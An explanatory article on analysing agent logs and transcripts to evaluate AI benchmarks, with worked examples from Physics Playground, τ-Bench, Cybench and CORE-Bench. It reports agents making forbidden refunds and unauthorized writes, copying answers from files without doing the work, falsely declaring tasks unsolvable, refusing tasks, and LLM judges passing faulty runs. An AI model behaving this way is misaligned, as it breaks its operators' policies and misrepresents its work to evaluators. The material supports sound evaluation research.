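In the original version of Physics Playground, players drew ramps and levers to get a ball to a balloon. A second version added levels in which they move sliders that control gravity, air resistance, and the ball's mass or bounciness. Almond, Shute and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Observable Outcomes in Game-Based Assessments*, describe how the designers used if-then rules to compute process indicators from the game's log. One rule counts how often a player adjusts the air resistance in a level:

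| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Event | The player manipulated a slider |
| Context | Any level that players solve with sliders |
| Conditions | The slider controls air resistance, and its new value differs from its old one |
| Action | Add 1 to the count |

If a player who has already made one adjustment moves the slider from 0 to 5, the count should go from 1 to 2. If the player only clicks the slider and leaves it at 0, the count should stay at 1. The program can distinguish these cases because each event includes both the old and new values.

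Almond and colleagues suggest saving such examples as tests, each with a starting state, an event and an expected result, and rerunning them whenever someone changes a rule. In their printed example, the count is 1 both before and after the adjustment, which is apparently a misprint that running the test would expose.

Other indicators depend on earlier events, so the program has to keep track of them. To measure the time a player spends on a level, excluding help videos, it has to start a timer when the level opens and pause it during each video. The rules also have to run in the right order. The program updates its counters and timers, checks whether the player has changed levels, sends the results for scoring, and only then resets everything for the next level. If it reset the counters before sending them, it would send every count as zero.

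Some of the game's events didn't include the level, so the program had to infer it from the most recent "level started" event. If a "level started" event was missing, the program would credit everything the player did in the new level to the old one.

In May 2019, about 200 students played the game for roughly five hours each and generated over 4.5 million events. Problems with the rules appeared on the first day. One level was named "Rabbits' hole" in one file and "Rabbit's Hole" in another, which a program treats as two different levels. The team had mostly tested the rules one at a time rather than together. Scoring was also too slow, mainly because the program processed huge numbers of events that no rule used.

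The team cut the scoring rules from 23 to nine and filtered out irrelevant events beforehand, which left about one event in 500 to process. The full log was still in the database, so the team could run the corrected program on the first day's play. If the game had stored only scores, the team would have had only the faulty ones.

### The airline's rules as code

The airline's evidence rules can take the same form:

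```text
WHEN a get_booking call succeeds
IF   the booking is the one the customer asked about
THEN set booking_opened to true

WHEN a get_policy call succeeds
IF   it returned the refund policy
THEN set policy_opened to true

WHEN the agent changes a balance or declines the request
IF   booking_opened or policy_opened is false
THEN set acted_unchecked to true

WHEN a refund completes
IF   the booking is more than 24 hours old
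THEN add 1 to forbidden_refunds
```

Applied to Run B, in which the agent paid a refund and reversed it 40 seconds later, the rules give these values:

| Event | acted_unchecked | forbidden_refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Run starts | False | 0 |
| Refund completes (12.0 seconds) | True | 1 |
| Reversal completes (52.0 seconds) | True | 1 |
| Agent declines | True | 1 |

A programmer might add a rule that subtracts 1 when the agent reverses a refund. The rule would correctly count outstanding refunds, but Run B would end with a count of zero and the violation would disappear from the results, even though it was in the log.

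In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) compared an even simpler rule with a language model. Im recorded every database write (a change an agent made to the data) in 2,160 runs on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench. The rule checked only whether the task called for a write and whether one had succeeded. GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model, judged each run from its transcript.

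Two people labeled 120 of the runs and confirmed 11 in which the agent made a change it shouldn't have. The model passed all 11, and it still passed 10 when Im gave it the full transcripts. The strongest model Im tried passed six. When Im added the policy document, that model caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs.

The rule also caught all 11, because a run counted among them only if it contained an unexpected write, which is what the rule detects. A fairer comparison uses all 53 runs in which the people judged that the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data. The rule caught 24 of these, and four versions of the small model caught between six and nine. The benchmark's grader, which compares the final database with the correct one, caught 40. The rule does worse than the grader because it accepts any write in a task that calls for one, even if the agent cancels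 the wrong booking.

### From keywords to a refusal scanner

Fixed rules work less well on language. When models scored unexpectedly low on Cybench's hacking challenges, Dubois and colleagues suspected that the models were refusing tasks. Their keyword search missed many refusals, so they built a scanner that used a language model.

They began by narrowing the question. "Can we trust this score?" became "Are agents failing because they refuse?", and they listed signs of refusal that a reader could find in a transcript. Some agents stated outright that they wouldn't continue, while others drifted into unrelated activity. The rubric had four categories:

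| Category | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| No refusal | Makes a genuine attempt |
| Partial refusal | Objects at some point but still gets somewhere with the task |
| Indirect refusal | Avoids the task without openly refusing |
| Critical refusal | Keeps refusing and never tries |

The scanner had to read each transcript to the end, because an agent that refuses at first may comply later. Dubois and colleagues tried the scanner on ten transcripts and then on ten more. The scanner's model sometimes started working on the hacking challenge instead of grading the transcript, so they rewrote the prompt to make its job clearer.

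They then compared the scanner's labels with a researcher's labels on 400 runs. To score a yes-or-no label, analysts often use F1, which combines the refusals correctly found (TP), the false alarms (FP) and the refusals missed (FN):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The scanner's F1 score was 0.998, the same as if it had missed one of 250 refusals and raised no false alarms (498 / 499 ≈ 0.998). It also chose the right category, out of four, in 99.0 percent of runs, or about four mistakes in 400.

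These results are excellent but probably a little optimistic. While reviewing them, the researchers noticed that some agents gave up and claimed the challenge was unsolvable. They added this behavior to the definition of indirect refusal and compared the scanner with the same labeled runs again. Those runs had already influenced the rubric, so a new held-out set would be a better test. The paper also names GPT-5 as the scanner's model but attributes the scores to Claude Sonnet 4, which matters because Dubois and colleagues advise validating a scanner again whenever its model changes.

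With these labels, evaluators can rerun the attempts in which an agent refused, or report refusals separately from failures.

### Scanners for less obvious patterns

Refusals are fairly easy to recognize once they are defined. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built scanners for four faults that are harder to judge, and compared the scanners' results with human labels on runs they had not used for development.

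| Fault the scanner looks for | F1 with GPT-5.4 | F1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| An agent could pass by guessing | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| The answer was available to the agent | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The required answer format was unclear | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| A tool or the environment failed | 0.27 | 0.14 |

The tool-failure scanner did worst, possibly because commands often fail and the transcript doesn't show which failures the designers intended. CORE-Bench, for example, deliberately leaves out Python packages so that agents have to install them, but the scanners flagged this as a fault. Giving the scanner the benchmark's documentation might help.

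Even these scanners found real problems. In one CORE-Bench task, the agent was supposed to run three programs and report the labels on the resulting graph. The labels were written in the graph's code file, so the agent copied them without running anything. The scanner could cite the messages where this happened because the log contained both the file's text and the agent's commands.

The scanners may perform worse than the table suggests, because the people labeling the test runs could see the scanners' output. Mohl and colleagues also warn that reviewers may have missed faults in long transcripts.

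Choosing runs for people to label takes some care when faults are rare. A random sample might contain almost none, so the researchers deliberately included many runs that a scanner had flagged. The results then need weighting. Suppose the airline's scanner flags 100 of 1,000 runs, and reviewers read 25 flagged runs and 25 of the other 900. They find 20 real violations among the flagged runs and one among the rest. It looks as if the scanner caught 20 of 21 violations, or 95 percent. But each flagged run in the sample represents four runs, while each unflagged one represents 36:

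violations caught = (20 × 4) / (20 × 4 + 1 × 36) = 80 / 116 ≈ 69%

One missed violation makes a large difference, so the reviewers would need to read more unflagged runs before relying on the 69 percent.

Reviewers who find no faults also need to know what fault rate they can rule out. Mohl and colleagues estimate that a person needs to review 75 runs to rule out a fault rate of 5 percent or more, assuming that people notice 80 percent of faults. If 5 percent of runs had faults, the chance of finding none in 75 runs would be (1 − 0.05 × 0.8)⁷⁵, or about 4.7 percent. A scanner that detects only half of the faults would need about 120 runs to rule out the same rate.

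### Relating labels to scores

A behavior can be common in a log and still have little effect on the score. Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend counting how often it occurs in successes and failures before calculating anything else.

Suppose agents pass 100 of 200 runs, and a scanner finds that they tried to look up the answer in 30 of the 200. If 27 of those 30 runs failed, counting the three that passed as failures lowers the score from 50 to 48.5 percent. If 27 of the 30 passed, counting those as failures lowers it to 36.5 percent.

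In the first case, the success rate is 3/30 = 10 percent when agents looked for the answer and 97/170 = 57 percent when they didn't, a risk ratio of about 0.18. This doesn't show that looking for the answer caused the failures, because agents may start looking when they are already stuck.

If the same count shows that a label meant to identify failures is more common in successful runs, the rubric may be wrong, or the grader may be passing runs it should fail.

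### Half of τ-Bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues used this approach to check τ-Bench Airline with runs from 13 models. They measured the probability that a model completes a task in all of five attempts. If a model succeeded in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate is the number of ways to choose five of the c successes divided by the number of ways to choose five of the n attempts. For nine successes in ten attempts, the estimate is 126 / 252 = 0.5.

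They started with tasks that agents passed less than 5 percent of the time, especially those on which stronger models did relatively worse. Language models compared the transcripts with the policy and the answer key, and the researchers then checked each task by hand. The 25 tasks they judged faulty fall into three groups:

| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key conflicts with the policy | 9 | The key includes a cancellation that the policy forbids |
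| The simulated customer's instructions are ambiguous | 8 | The instructions don't specify which reservation to cancel |
| The database, a tool or the grader has an error | 8 | A tool for cabin upgrades changes only the price |

The average score rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent without these tasks, and those two figures are enough to work out how the models did on them:

- All 50 tasks: 50 × 0.208 = 10.4
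- The 25 tasks they kept: 25 × 0.400 = 10.0
- The 25 tasks they removed: 10.4 − 10.0 = 0.4, an average of 0.4 / 25 = 1.6%

The agents' behavior didn't change, since these are the same runs. Nearly all of the increase comes from removing tasks that almost every model failed to complete reliably. Removing any 25 tasks with such low scores would have roughly doubled the average, even if those tasks were fair but very hard. The new figure is therefore better than the old one only if the removed tasks were faulty.

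The evidence that the 25 tasks were faulty is fairly strong. The researchers identify a specific error in each one, which anyone with the policy, the database and the answer key can check. The Amazon team, which reviewed the same tasks separately, flagged 24, including 20 of these 25. If we remove only the 20 that both teams flagged, the remaining 30 tasks contribute between 10.0 and 10.4 to the total, so the average would be between 33 and 35 percent and most of the increase would remain.

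However, this analysis could find graders that were too strict but not graders that were too lenient, because it began with tasks that agents rarely passed and the rubric for the language models excluded any run that the benchmark had counted as a success. Cao and colleagues found that many apparent successes in τ-Bench involved violations, which suggests that 40.0 percent may be too high as a measure of good customer service.

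### Reading a run of 13 million tokens

Logs can also help when there is no simple score to correct. Pilditch and colleagues used Transect to study the run in which an agent wrote a machine-learning paper. Sub-agents accounted for 89 percent of the run's almost 13 million tokens. The agent's brief, which came from an unpublished paper by human researchers, was to find a way to detect when changes in incoming data would make a classifier less accurate.

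Transect put log data and labels from a language model on a single timeline. Sub-agent starts, messages from the human operator, context compactions and token counts came directly from the log. The language model labeled each of the main agent's 580 outputs with one research activity, such as debugging or interpreting evidence.

The run began with a long stretch of setting up tools and permissions, during which the operator sent many of the messages. In the middle, the agent alternated between building tests and running them. It spent the last part alternating between drafting the paper and reviewing it.

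The model labeled only two of the 580 outputs as forming a hypothesis, compared with 56 as reflecting and 27 as interpreting evidence. Self-review and writing took about 10.7 million tokens, while coming up with solutions took about 22,000. (The breakdown adds up to 14.5 million tokens, more than the total given for the run, so these figures are best treated as approximate.)

The agent may have spent very little effort on new ideas. But each output could have only one label, so a hypothesis inside a debugging message would not have been counted. The agent may also have done some of its thinking in reasoning that the log didn't contain. This was only one run, so it can't show how the agent usually works. Pilditch and colleagues suggest changing the setup, for example by requiring the agent to compare several ideas before it starts writing, and seeing whether the pattern changes over repeated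 runs.

They also traced how agents shared files. The log contained 922 cases in which one session read a file that another had written, and two-thirds of these involved the paper's folder. In one case, a sub-agent told to fix nine problems opened the review that described them. It is harder to tell whether the sub-agent fixed them, because the log didn't consistently keep file versions or what each sub-agent returned. The researchers list both among the fields that would make such analysis easier.

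### The fields behind each result

| Result | Fields it needed | What would go wrong without them |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustments to a slider | Old value, new value, current level | Clicks that changed nothing would count as adjustments |
| Forbidden writes on τ²-bench | Each write and its result, whether the task called for one | Failed attempts would look the same as real changes |
| Refusals on Cybench | All messages, and whether the run finished | A crash could look like an agent giving up |
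| Faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline | Policy, customer messages, tool results, answer key | Nobody could tell an agent's mistake from an error in the key |
| Effort spent on ideas | Text and tokens of every output, links between agents and sub-agents | Most of the work would be missing or credited to the wrong activity |

### Why agreement isn't validity

Pilditch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 label every output five times, and all five labels matched for 81.7 percent of outputs. The labels are therefore fairly stable, but they could still be wrong, because the model could misinterpret "hypothesis" the same way all five times. Pilditch and colleagues make the same point and say that testing validity would require labels from independent experts.

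Im's results show that a model's verdicts can be stable but inaccurate. When the small model judged the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time. Its verdicts matched the benchmark grader's only 56.2 percent of the time, because it passed 92.3 percent of the runs that the grader failed. Human labels of whether the agent had handled the task correctly suggest that the model was usually wrong when it disagreed with the grader. By those labels, the model wrongly passed an estimated 39.9 percent of all runs and wrongly failed only 1.8 percent.

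Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a similar problem among 21 models that judged which of two chatbot answers was better. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B were highly consistent when they repeated a judgment, but they chose the answer in one position about 62 and 69 percent of the time, respectively. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position half the time.

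Even agreement with people can be misleading. If 90 percent of an agent's runs are good, a judge that passes everything will agree with human reviewers 90 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

For the judge that passes everything, pₑ is also 0.9, so κ = 0. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human ratings, Norman and colleagues' best judge agreed with people 84.9 percent of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. Chance doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, because with two equally common verdicts, pₑ would be 0.5 and kappa about 0.70. Some of the difference probably comes from ties, which the 84.9 percent leaves out.

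Evaluators sometimes combine several judges, hoping their errors will cancel out. If three judges are each wrong 20 percent of the time, their majority vote is wrong 10.4 percent of the time when their errors are independent, but 20 percent of the time when they all make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore treats the independence of judges' errors as a separate property and measures how strongly the errors correlate.

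Language models share errors. In the τ-Bench Airline analysis, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both flagged 29 tasks as faulty. GPT-5 found only 23 of the 25 faulty tasks on the researchers' list, so at least six of the 29 were not on it. Counting the models' agreement as confirmation would have added those tasks to the list.

Human labels are the usual standard for validity, but they can be unreliable too. Im's two reviewers still had a kappa of only 0.31 on policy compliance after they discussed their criteria and relabeled the runs, and they had to settle the remaining disagreements in a meeting. Labeling every run "compliant" would have matched about 69 percent of the final labels, at least as many as any of the four main automated methods matched. When two careful people with the same policy can't agree, evaluators should probably clarify the policy or the rubric before they try a better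 model.

### Objections to log analysis

Kirgis and colleagues respond to three objections, one of which is that better benchmarks would make log analysis unnecessary. They accept this in principle but argue that no designer can anticipate everything an agent will do.

Many faults can be found without any transcripts. Mohl and colleagues describe an automated auditor called BenchGuard, which found 83.3 percent of the known faults in one benchmark from its other materials and 91.7 percent when it also had full transcripts. A careful review of the tasks should therefore come first, since it takes fewer resources and can happen before any agent runs. But it will miss some faults. τ-Bench's designers wrote each airline task to have a single correct outcome, and half of the tasks still appear to have been faulty. Log analysis also helps improve benchmarks, because designers can fix each fault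 it uncovers.

Another objection is that only outcomes matter. Kirgis and colleagues mainly reply that a benchmark should predict future behavior, not just record one success. Im's study partly supports the objection, because the benchmark's outcome check caught all 11 forbidden writes, while the small model reading the transcripts missed nearly all of them. If a mistake leaves a permanent trace in the database, checking the database is the best way to find it.

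But some mistakes leave no such trace. Im cites a study by Rabinovich and colleagues of the same benchmark's airline tasks, in which 8 to 17 percent of the calls that changed data broke the policy even though the final database was correct. Even if scoring used only outcomes and left such cases to a separate safety test, that test would also depend on a log, because it would need to detect violations during the run.

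The remaining objection is that model judges bring back the problems that log analysis was supposed to solve, because a model that scans logs can be wrong just as a benchmark's grader can, and someone then has to evaluate it. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a good grader, because looking for one specific behavior in a transcript is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps.

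Scanner accuracy varies by behavior. The Cybench scanner recognized refusals almost perfectly, while one of Mohl and colleagues' tool-failure scanners was nearly useless. Evaluators therefore have to measure a scanner's errors for each behavior, model and benchmark. When the evidence is in structured fields, as with completed refunds, they can avoid these errors by using an if-then rule instead.

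This objection is also about cost, since having a model read million-token transcripts is expensive and the money could pay for more runs. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a model has to read each transcript only a few times, and that reading a small number closely is more informative than adding runs. The τ-Bench case supports them, because a thousand more attempts at a task with a wrong answer key would only have given evaluators a very precise estimate of how often agents matched the wrong answer.
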